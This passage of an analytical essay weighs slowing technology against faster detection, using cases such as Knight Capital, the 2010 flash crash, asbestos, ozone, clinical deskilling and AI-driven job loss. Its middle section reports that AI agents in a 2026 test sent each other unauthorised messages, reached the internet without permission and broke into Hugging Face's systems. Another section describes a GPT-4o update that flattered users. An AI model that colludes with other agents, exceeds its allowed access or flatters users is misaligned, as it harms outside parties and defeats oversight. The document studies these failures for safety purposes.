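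A tenfold slowdown might still not have been enough. Knight had survived a loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data. To keep the August 2012 loss to that amount, the servers would have had to run about 61 times more slowly (k = 61), which would also have delayed customers' ordinary orders.

An automatic stop would have been a better remedy. The account's $2 million limit did not trigger an automatic halt, so employees had to know the limit and notice that Knight had passed it. If the servers had stopped at $2 million and Knight had lost about 7% of its position, as it actually did, the loss would have been about $140,000, plus any losses from orders already in the market. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the servers with those that entered. That check could have caught the fault without delaying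 normal orders.

Knight's response also shows a weakness in the damage formulas, which assume a constant rate of harm until it stops. During the 45 minutes, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. If customers' orders were spread evenly across the servers, this could have made the damage rate up to eight times as high. A throttle would have given the technicians more time before they tried a repair, but they also lacked a rule for when to disconnect a faulty system, which they could have done without understanding the fault.

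### The five-second pause of May 2010

Two years earlier, a pause of only five seconds had helped end a collapse in the market for E-mini futures contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) contains the findings of the two US agencies that investigated the collapse, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

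A fund manager's computer program sold about 35,000 E-minis in an already falling market between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, FOW's summary of the regulators' findings. Investors like the fund manager, who trade to take or reduce a lasting position, sold about 80,000 contracts in total and bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to rise, even though the program kept selling until 2:51.

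At its average pace, the program would have sold only about 220 contracts during the five-second pause, less than 1% of what it had already sold. The pause helped because other people and programs had time to place buy orders while prices could not fall. IFM (2011), a financial-markets institute, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through. A throttle that slowed all orders equally would have delayed the buyers as much as the sellers.

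The exchange's computers also halted trading without waiting for anyone to recognise a problem. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. Those sales can push the price down further and trigger more stop-loss orders. The computers looked for the conditions in which such a chain was about to start, and halted trading as soon as they found them. Detection and response took almost no time because the exchange had chosen both the warning sign and the action in advance. Because this kind of damage multiplies, a brief pause could prevent much more selling than it directly held back.

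The same pause would have saved Knight only about $850,000 of its $460 million loss, because its faulty server would have resumed sending orders five seconds later. A short pause works when the system can recover on its own once the pressure stops, but somebody had to switch Knight's software off.

Even in 2010, the pause solved only part of the problem. A second crisis had broken out in the market for individual shares, where the E-mini pause did not apply. Investors who had sold at the bottom also got nothing back when prices recovered. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators concluded that the pause had worked well that day but might be too short after a major news event. Traders can withdraw an order within seconds, but they may need much longer to work out what news means for a company.

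### Intruders in computer networks

Intruders who break into an organisation's computers usually have days to do harm before they are discovered. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on investigations by Google's security consultants, gives a median of 14 days between intrusion and discovery in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024.

Intruders spread much faster than that. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. The average was about 65% faster than in 2024, according to CrowdStrike's summary of the same research. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group. Mandiant found that the median time before the second group had access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

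A defender would have to slow the intruder by a factor of about 700 to make 29 minutes of work last 14 days. An organisation can limit how quickly an account connects to new machines or copies files, but a limit that strict would also stop employees from working. If the organisation discovered the intrusion within an hour, slowing the intruder by a factor of about two would be enough. The comparison is rough, because the two companies investigated different incidents and one figure is a median while the other is an average. But a factor of 700 is so large that no reasonable correction would make limiting speed enough without faster detection.

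Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. In ransomware cases, where criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment, the attackers told them 44% of the time. Attackers normally send a ransom note once they have done enough damage to demand money, so slowing them down would delay the note without reducing the damage done before it, unless somebody noticed the intrusion in the extra time.

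The 14-day median also leaves out every intrusion that nobody has found. Suppose investigators found 60 intrusions after a median of 14 days, while another 40 stayed hidden for longer than any of these. The median for all 100 would be the time that only ten of the 60 known cases exceeded, which could be months. Mandiant's figures also cover only its own investigations, so they miss minor intrusions that organisations handle themselves, which could make the typical intrusion look longer than it is.

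A rising median can be partly good news, because it goes up when investigators find more long-hidden intruders. Mandiant attributes the increase mainly to spies and to North Koreans who get remote computing jobs under false identities. Both groups went undetected for a median of 122 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) cites cases involving one type of malware that lasted nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discovered such an intrusion, the records of how it began would have been gone for about ten months.

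Mandiant recommends treating minor alerts as signs that a serious attack may follow. That makes sense when a second group can take over in 22 seconds, but it also leads to more investigations that find nothing. Automatically isolating a suspicious computer is one way to act quickly on a weak signal, provided staff can easily reconnect it if the alarm was false.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

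In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their ability to attack software. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of these took part in the intrusion (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

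The dates below combine the two companies' accounts, including OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
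| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI has repaired the affected service; agents regain internet access |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First recorded action of the campaign that reached Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's working systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recorded action; Hugging Face has cut off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
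| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion, too late to limit the harm there, but it still mattered for OpenAI, whose systems the agents had meanwhile attacked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in OpenAI's systems. At Hugging Face, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had reached was five datasets, which seemed to relate to the test.

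The alert of 27 June was the best opportunity to intervene. If the staff on call had stopped the test that day, the campaign would not have started 12 days later. Axios quotes OpenAI's admission that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The decision was harder than it now looks, because a security team sees many alerts and can't halt a test for each one. But by 27 June another team had already seen both the messages and the internet access, and the managers who handled the July investigation didn't know what that team had found.

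Hugging Face had a similar problem on a shorter timescale. Its AI-based tools identified an attack from several weak signals, but the system didn't mark the alert as critical, so it didn't page the on-call team immediately. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the company considers this a mistake that lost it valuable time. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a fix that gets serious signals to a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

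### What a tenfold slowdown would have changed

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. The records cover 107.8 hours, or about four and a half days, an average of about 160 actions an hour. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) says the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI had limited all the agents together to a tenth of that average rate, they could have taken only about 16 actions an hour.

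If the agents had worked at a tenth of the speed and people had still ended the campaign on 13 July, the agents would have taken only about 1,760 actions. They would probably not have entered Hugging Face. Getting in took them about two days at full speed, so the slower agents would have needed until about 29 July.

But in that case Hugging Face would have had nothing to discover on 13 July, and OpenAI would have had to stop the agents. In the most favourable case, OpenAI's alert would still have come on 19 July, ten days before the break-in. That is hard to believe, because the alert was a reaction to the agents' unusual activity, which slower agents would have produced later. If the alert had also taken ten times as long, it would have come in mid-October.

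If Hugging Face could have recognised the attack only after seeing the same number of actions, the campaign would have lasted 45 days and ended around 23 August, with 25 days inside the company's systems. The agents would still have taken about 17,600 actions, so the throttle would have prevented nothing.

The second version is probably closer to the truth. Hugging Face's staff "had to correlate thousands of low-signal events across several systems", according to a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. With a tenth as many events each day, the attack would have been harder to tell from normal traffic. But 45 days include six weekends and many routine checks, any of which might have exposed the agents by chance.

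A throttle would have helped between the alert and the cut-off, because Hugging Face already had its evidence. Each hour of delay allowed about 160 more actions, compared with about 16 if the agent had been slowed to a tenth of its speed. If the response took 24 hours, for example, the throttle would have prevented about 3,500 actions, or a fifth of the total. Paging someone within five minutes would have prevented almost all of those actions without a throttle.

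The number of actions is also a poor measure of damage. Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and a small number of successes did the harm. The estimate of 29 July assumes that the agents made steady progress. If instead each attempt had the same small chance of success, and breaking in took about 7,800 attempts on average (roughly the number the agents actually needed), the agents would still have had about a 20% chance of breaking in by 13 July, after 1,760 attempts.

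It would also have mattered whether OpenAI limited each agent separately or all of them together. If about 700 agents shared the 17,600 actions equally, each took only about 25 in four and a half days, so a cap of ten actions an hour per agent would have looked strict but made almost no difference. Only a limit on their combined actions could have slowed the campaign, and OpenAI would not have seen the need for one without knowing that the agents were working together.

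Hugging Face also shortened its response by using AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, when this would usually take days. The first models it tried refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Other organisations could save the time spent switching by choosing and testing such a model before they need it.

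The case also helps in judging the length of the waiting periods that Amodei proposed. OpenAI took 69 days, from 12 May to 20 July, to get from the first unauthorised message to a full understanding of what its agents were doing. A 60-day wait starting with that message would have ended on 11 July, the day the agents entered Hugging Face. The comparison isn't exact, since the messages began during training and the wait would start only after training. Still, it suggests that 60 days can pass without result if nobody with authority connects the warning signs.

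### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots can also do harm through the way they talk to people. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, praising poor ideas, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging their anger or impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem from users' reactions, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, and the process took about a day.

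Detection therefore took about three days and the response about two. This was much faster than for Anthropic's faults later that year, which at first affected a small share of requests. The damage is impossible to count because nobody knows how many of the about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week acted on bad advice.

OpenAI published an explanation on 2 May. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a small trial, where users seemed to like it. But people often like flattery, so the fault would look like an improvement in a trial that measured their approval. The company had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the influence that had kept flattery in check. None of its required pre-release tests measured flattery directly.

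Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway, because the measurements looked good and the testers' impression was hard to quantify. It later concluded that this was the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements looked good.

The public discovered the fault by comparing conversations that thousands of people had posted online. A person who receives a compliment has little reason to suspect the software, but the praise looked ridiculous when readers saw it given to one bad idea after another.

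Suppose the company had given the update to only a tenth of its users. If recognizing the problem depended on how many strange conversations people posted, it would have taken about 30 days instead of three. Exposure before recognition would still have been equivalent to three days of use by everyone. The two-day response would have added only 0.2 days, for a total of 3.2 instead of five. Limiting the release would have reduced total exposure by about a third, but the affected users would have had a flattering chatbot for a month. For someone relying on it during a crisis, that could be worse than having it for a few days.

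A test for flattery could have found the fault before anyone outside the company saw it. For example, testers could have given the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans and counted how often each praised them. They would not have needed a large group of users, but someone would have had to think of flattery as a possible fault, which is why the expert testers' vague unease was valuable.

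### Legal deadlines for reporting

Lawmakers have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours.

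The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the first report:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
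| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Act also has deadlines of two to 15 days for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them by up to 16 months.

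All these deadlines are longer than the Knight Capital incident, and several are longer than the Hugging Face intrusion. They also start only when a company discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved, so a company that takes months to recognise a harm can still comply fully with either set of rules. OpenAI recognised its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and announced it the next day, so it could have met even a two-day deadline, although the intrusion had ended a week earlier.

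Starting the reporting period at the alert of 27 June would have made a large difference in this case. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 2 July, a week before the campaign began, and a fifteen-day deadline on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. But a rule that required a report for every such alert would overwhelm the authorities with false alarms, and on 27 June the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI.

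The definitions exclude some harms. California's focuses on catastrophic risks, deaths and injuries, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, so it would be hard to apply to a chatbot's flattery. The GPT-4o update would probably not have required a report there, even though it reached far more people than the intrusion did.

Reports can still shorten the next incident, because other companies learn what to look for. In the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios.

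## Harms that take years to notice

Reporting deadlines are of little use against harms that grow so gradually that people take years to recognise them. Meanwhile, people may come to depend on whatever is causing the harm, so repair gets harder the longer detection takes.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, changing it has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only once people have deployed them widely and built them into the economy.

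Lead in petrol illustrates the second half of the dilemma. Refiners added it to stop engines from knocking, and carmakers designed engines that relied on it. By the time governments wanted to remove the lead, refineries and cars had to change together.

The model represents this as a repair rate that falls over time. At half speed, damage from the hypothetical activity levelled off at the tolerance of 500 units because 10% of it healed each day. If that repair rate halves every year, keeping damage within the tolerance requires slowing the activity to a quarter of its full speed after one year (k = 4) and an eighth after two (k = 8).

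But dependence often grows with use. Suppose the repair rate halves only after each year's worth of full-speed use. Slowing the activity then also preserves people's ability to repair the damage, and a constant k of about 3.1 is enough for the first two years. Slowing the activity helps much less when dependence grows with time regardless of use, as when the last employees who remember the old system retire.

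Slowing adoption may also delay the discovery of harm. If people discover the harm only through use, they may be just as dependent on the technology when they recognise the problem as they would have been at full speed. But if the evidence emerges with time, as it does for a slow disease, slower adoption leaves them less dependent when it appears.

Collingridge thought prediction was too unreliable to solve the dilemma, and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. They should be able to discover and undo a mistake quickly and at little expense, and the mistake should do little damage in the meantime. A hospital could follow this advice by renting diagnostic software by the month, keeping its old equipment and having doctors do some examinations without the software. If the software turns out to be harmless, the hospital will have paid for flexibility it didn't need.

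*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reviews Collingridge's work in light of later concerns about accountability and the role of experts. Those concerns matter here because a decision is easy to correct only if someone with the power to reverse it is willing to call it a mistake.

### Asbestos

*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories from the European Environment Agency, describes harms that took so long to appear that by the time anyone acted, it was too late to prevent decades of further consequences. The dates below come mostly from its chapter on asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral whose fibres damage the lungs.

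| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1879 | Mining of white asbestos begins in Thetford, Canada |
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reports lung injuries among asbestos workers |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among female textile workers; a British inquiry leaves asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease |
| 1918 | Insurers in the United States and Canada are refusing to cover asbestos workers |
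| 1930 | A British study finds asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those employed for 20 years or more |
| 1931 | Britain regulates dust in parts of the manufacturing process |
| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the normal risk of lung cancer among workers exposed for at least 20 years |
| 1960 | Researchers in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen |
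| 1964 | Most experts accept that asbestos causes mesothelioma |
| 1969 | Britain tightens its rules but still ignores the cancers |
| 1998–99 | Britain and the EU adopt bans; member states have until 2005 to comply |

Britain's ban took effect 101 years after Deane's report, but Bartrip's *Too little too late* warns that it is hard to establish when the danger became clear, and says this is conventionally dated to the mid to late 1920s. The gap is 69 years if counted from the 1930 study and 35 if counted from the consensus on mesothelioma. Much of the delay therefore came after the harm had been detected. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* reports that the authorities brought only two prosecutions under the 1931 rules in 37 years.

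Reducing the dust even helped to prolong the argument about safety. Disease appeared 10 to 40 years after exposure, so the evidence always came from dustier workplaces than the current ones. If dust levels halve every 20 years and a cancer takes 40 years to develop, the cancers doctors see today come from air four times as dusty as the air workers now breathe. A manufacturer can say that present conditions are safe, and nobody can check for another 40 years. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". A London doctor gave the British inquiry the same reassurance in 1906.

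People also missed the harm because they looked at groups that excluded victims. The 1930 study examined only current workers, so it missed those who had left because they were ill. In the 1980s, workers cited the healthy pensioners at the factory's annual party as proof that the factory was safe, but that group excluded everyone asbestos had killed.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, and 52,600 victims were expected there between 1969 and 2030. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of them. The other 18,600 would still have fallen ill, even though that ban would have come almost as soon as experts agreed that asbestos causes mesothelioma. If harm is proportional to exposure, halving exposure from 1965 to 1993 would have spared about 17,000 people without revealing the danger any sooner. So slowing down can be worthwhile even when it doesn't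 speed up detection, provided people don't take the lower exposure as proof of safety.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. Industry had used CFCs since the first half of the twentieth century, but nobody noticed them building up in the air until the early 1970s, when scientists began using a more sensitive instrument.

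In 1974, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. According to the chronology in *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community agreed on voluntary limits in 1979. A United Nations group began work on a treaty in 1981. Twenty nations signed a general convention in March 1985, the same year that Joe Farman and colleagues reported the hole over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production.

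The response began before anyone had observed the ozone hole because chemists had found a mechanism for ozone loss and could measure the gas responsible. For some other slow harms, people can also monitor the cause long before they can count the victims. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) calls the reaction to the 1974 warning an immediate global response. It was immediate compared with the response to asbestos, but the treaty still took 13 years.

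The original treaty only slowed emissions, by requiring industrialised countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the century. That would not have been enough, because CFC-12, one of the most common, remains in the atmosphere for about a century, so only about 1% of it breaks down each year. By the formula for damage that heals, steady emissions at half the original rate would have built up to 50 years' worth of emissions at the full rate, far more than was already in the air. Governments later agreed to phase the chemicals out, and Willi and colleagues report that this has eliminated almost 99% of the production and consumption of the controlled chemicals.

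Even so, the ozone layer is recovering slowly. The United Nations' weather agency, WMO, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000. It expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Full recovery would then come about 92 years after the 1974 warning. These dates come from a 2022 assessment, which NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) will replace when the full report appears at the end of the year.

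Weather can hide the ozone layer's recovery for a year or more. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. A strong ring of polar winds enlarged the 2026 hole, which averaged 25 million square kilometres. It would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. Anyone judging the Montreal Protocol by either year alone would have misread its effect, and the same variation could hide a slow deterioration.

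Even a successful treaty needs continued measurement. The Montreal Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making others, on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are slowing the recovery. The monitoring network is shrinking, and WMO says the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

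### Why these cases can't show how often warnings are right

The European Environment Agency chose most of its cases because they had gone wrong. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, acknowledge that most were "false negatives", in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. These cases can show how delay happens, but not what proportion of warnings deserve action. If 10 out of 100 warnings prove correct, studying only those 10 will make early action seem right every time and leave out what would be lost by acting on the other 90.

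Hansen and colleagues looked for false alarms among 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and found only four that met their definition. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. The count depends on how one classifies uncertain risks, so the true rate of false alarms could be much higher.

The European Environment Agency says in its introduction that most of the writers had also taken part in the events they described: Farman wrote the chapter on ozone, and Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. Their involvement gives the chronologies valuable detail, but makes the writers less suitable as neutral judges of what officials should have known. In its conclusions, the agency also distinguishes ignorance from uncertainty, and classes ozone damage before 1974 as a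 case of ignorance. There was no warning of the damage before then, so a rule about heeding warnings could not have helped.

### Loss of skill among doctors

AI may weaken skills that people need when it is unavailable or wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

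The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The AI-assisted examinations found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the original rate. That is hard to explain by loss of unaided skill alone, though the AI may have made up for only part of the loss. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to use AI for some months, and then tested all of them without it, could separate the effect of lost skill from that of workload.

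If the loss is real, its consequences will take years to appear. A 2014 American study by Corley and colleagues found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer in the years after the examination. By that relationship, a six-point fall would mean about 20% more such cancers. This is a rough guide, because the relationship may not hold for a change caused by AI.

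Doctors could hardly have noticed the decline in their own work. Each performed about 34 unaided examinations in the later period, so a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% meant finding adenomas in about two fewer patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, a doctor would need roughly 820 unaided examinations in each period. A hospital that used AI for every patient would have no unaided examinations to compare, and would learn about the loss only when the software failed.

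### Employment

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found a 13% relative fall in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. The declines were concentrated where AI tends to replace tasks rather than assist with them, which is evidence that AI caused them. But technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, so AI may not explain the whole fall.

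In October 2025, researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT. This finding can be correct even if employment among the affected young workers fell by 13%. If those workers hold 2% of all jobs, such a fall reduces total employment by only about a quarter of one per cent. Neither the Yale study nor the one that found the 13% fall covers 2026, so they provide little evidence about the effects of the more capable AI agents now in use.

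Official statistics can be slow to show a change like this for several reasons:

- **Small samples.** The main American household survey contacts about 60,000 households a month. That is enough for a national unemployment rate, but probably includes fewer than a hundred programmers aged 22 to 25.
- **Averaging over time.** Detailed official figures on occupations combine surveys from three years. In a plain average of six half-yearly surveys, a sudden 12% fall would first appear as 2%.
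- **Late corrections.** In September 2025, the statistics agency estimated that the United States had had 911,000 fewer jobs that March than its monthly figures had shown.
- **Jobs that never existed.** A company that stops hiring graduates dismisses nobody, so the change doesn't appear in records of layoffs.

Payroll companies can provide faster and more detailed figures, but their customers may not represent all employers. A government could reduce the delay by combining the companies' records with its own tax data.

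### When displacement outruns retraining

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models why the speed of adoption might matter even if AI eventually replaces the same number of jobs. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Displaced workers enter a queue for retraining and either move to other work or leave the labour force for good. The largest yearly displacement is

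share of jobs eventually automated × adoption speed / 4

If AI eventually automates 20% of jobs and the adoption speed is 0.4 a year, adoption takes 11 years to go from 10% to 90% complete, and displacement peaks at 2% of the workforce a year. At half the speed, the same adoption takes 22 years and displacement peaks at 1% a year.

In this model, if 20% of displaced workers waiting for jobs find one each year and 5% give up, one in five eventually leaves the workforce, however fast adoption is. Faster adoption raises that share only if a crowded queue for jobs and falling wages in the remaining jobs lead more people to give up. If those pressures raise the yearly rate of giving up to 10%, one in three leaves.

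Levy Yeyati proves that faster adoption causes more permanent departures, and that companies adopt AI faster than is best because none of them bears the harm of lengthening the queue for everyone else's workers. Better retraining raises the best speed, so Levy Yeyati favours investing in retraining and then letting adoption accelerate, rather than just holding AI back.

Several assumptions limit the conclusions the model can support. In the model, nobody who leaves the labour force returns, although some discouraged workers do in reality. The main version also ignores the effect of higher output on wages. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this overstates both departures and the case for intervention. However, the model also assumes that the number of retraining places grows in proportion to the queue, which makes fast adoption look better.

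Suppose instead that colleges can retrain at most 1.2% of the workforce each year. In the faster example, displacement exceeds that limit for about seven and a half years, and the backlog reaches 3.7% of the workforce. In the slower example, displacement never exceeds the limit, so a throttle with k = 2 would prevent the backlog even if official statistics never showed that AI was the cause.

### Gradual loss of human influence

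Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control over their societies without any AI system seizing power. In their view, institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads through human minds. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, and anyone who refuses loses ground to competitors. The losses also reinforce one another, because people with less economic power have less influence over the laws that could protect it.

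This is Collingridge's dilemma in an extreme form, since people need influence to regain influence. A simple equation, which is not in the paper, shows the effect. Let D be the share of human influence already lost, and suppose that people recover it in proportion both to what they have lost and to what they still have:

yearly change in D = r / k − repair rate × D × (1 − D)

With a repair rate of 10% a year, people can never recover more than 2.5 percentage points of influence a year. If full-speed adoption removes five points a year, they lose all their influence in about 31 years. At a quarter of the speed, the loss levels off at about 15%. If recovery did not depend on remaining influence, the loss would level off at 50% even at full speed. These numbers are invented, and influence is not really a single quantity, but the example shows why slowing adoption early could matter far more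 than slowing it late.

The best reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that AI systems faithful to their users could protect people's influence. A citizen with an expert AI adviser could understand a tax bill, notice that a policy harmed them and organise with others. People can also keep power without working. Pensioners vote, own property and have considerable political influence, and Norway remained a democracy after oil became a large source of its government's income.

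That reply is stronger against the claim that nobody would notice than against the claim that competition would keep people from acting. An adviser might warn a company's owner that replacing all its staff will weaken democracy, and the owner might agree but continue because a competitor would otherwise take the business. Pensioners' rights also depend on laws passed when governments relied heavily on people's work and taxes, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. The reply therefore works best if people secure votes, ownership and enforceable limits while they still have bargaining power. Slowing adoption would give them more time to secure these protections but would not ensure that they did.

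### Slowing a harm that nobody measures

A cap on AI use can help with an unmeasured harm if the damage is repaired without anyone recognising the problem. Suppose a doctor loses one point of unaided detection skill after every 100 examinations with AI and regains one after every 50 without it, up to the original level. If the doctor uses AI in 80 examinations out of 100, skill falls by 0.8 points and recovers by only 0.4. At 60 out of 100, the loss is 0.6 points and practice can restore up to 0.8, so the skill remains intact, as it would at any share below two-thirds. The cap works without anyone monitoring the doctor, but someone must first have measured the two rates to choose it.

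A health service might slow down in another way, by introducing AI in a tenth of its hospitals each year and using it for every patient there. If unaided detection falls by six percentage points in each hospital, the national average falls by 0.6 points a year for ten years, a decline small enough that ordinary variation can hide it at first. This plan puts fewer patients at risk in the early years, but it gives no doctor more unaided practice, and after ten years unaided detection has fallen by six points in every hospital.

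The health service can compare hospitals that have adopted AI with those that have not, as in a canary release. A few thousand unaided examinations would probably reveal the six-point gap in the first year, but the service has to plan them from the start, because the comparison is impossible once AI assists with every patient.

Unaided examinations are also an easy way to follow Collingridge's advice. If a hospital switches the software off for one randomly chosen day a month, its doctors practise the skill, its managers collect the figures and everyone learns how hard it would be to work without the software again. Some patients would lose the AI's help on those days, so the hospital should have a second doctor review the recordings. An employer could also have staff handle a sample of cases without AI and record how many they get right and how long they take. If the results worsen each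 year, the employer is becoming more dependent on AI, even if customers haven't noticed any harm.
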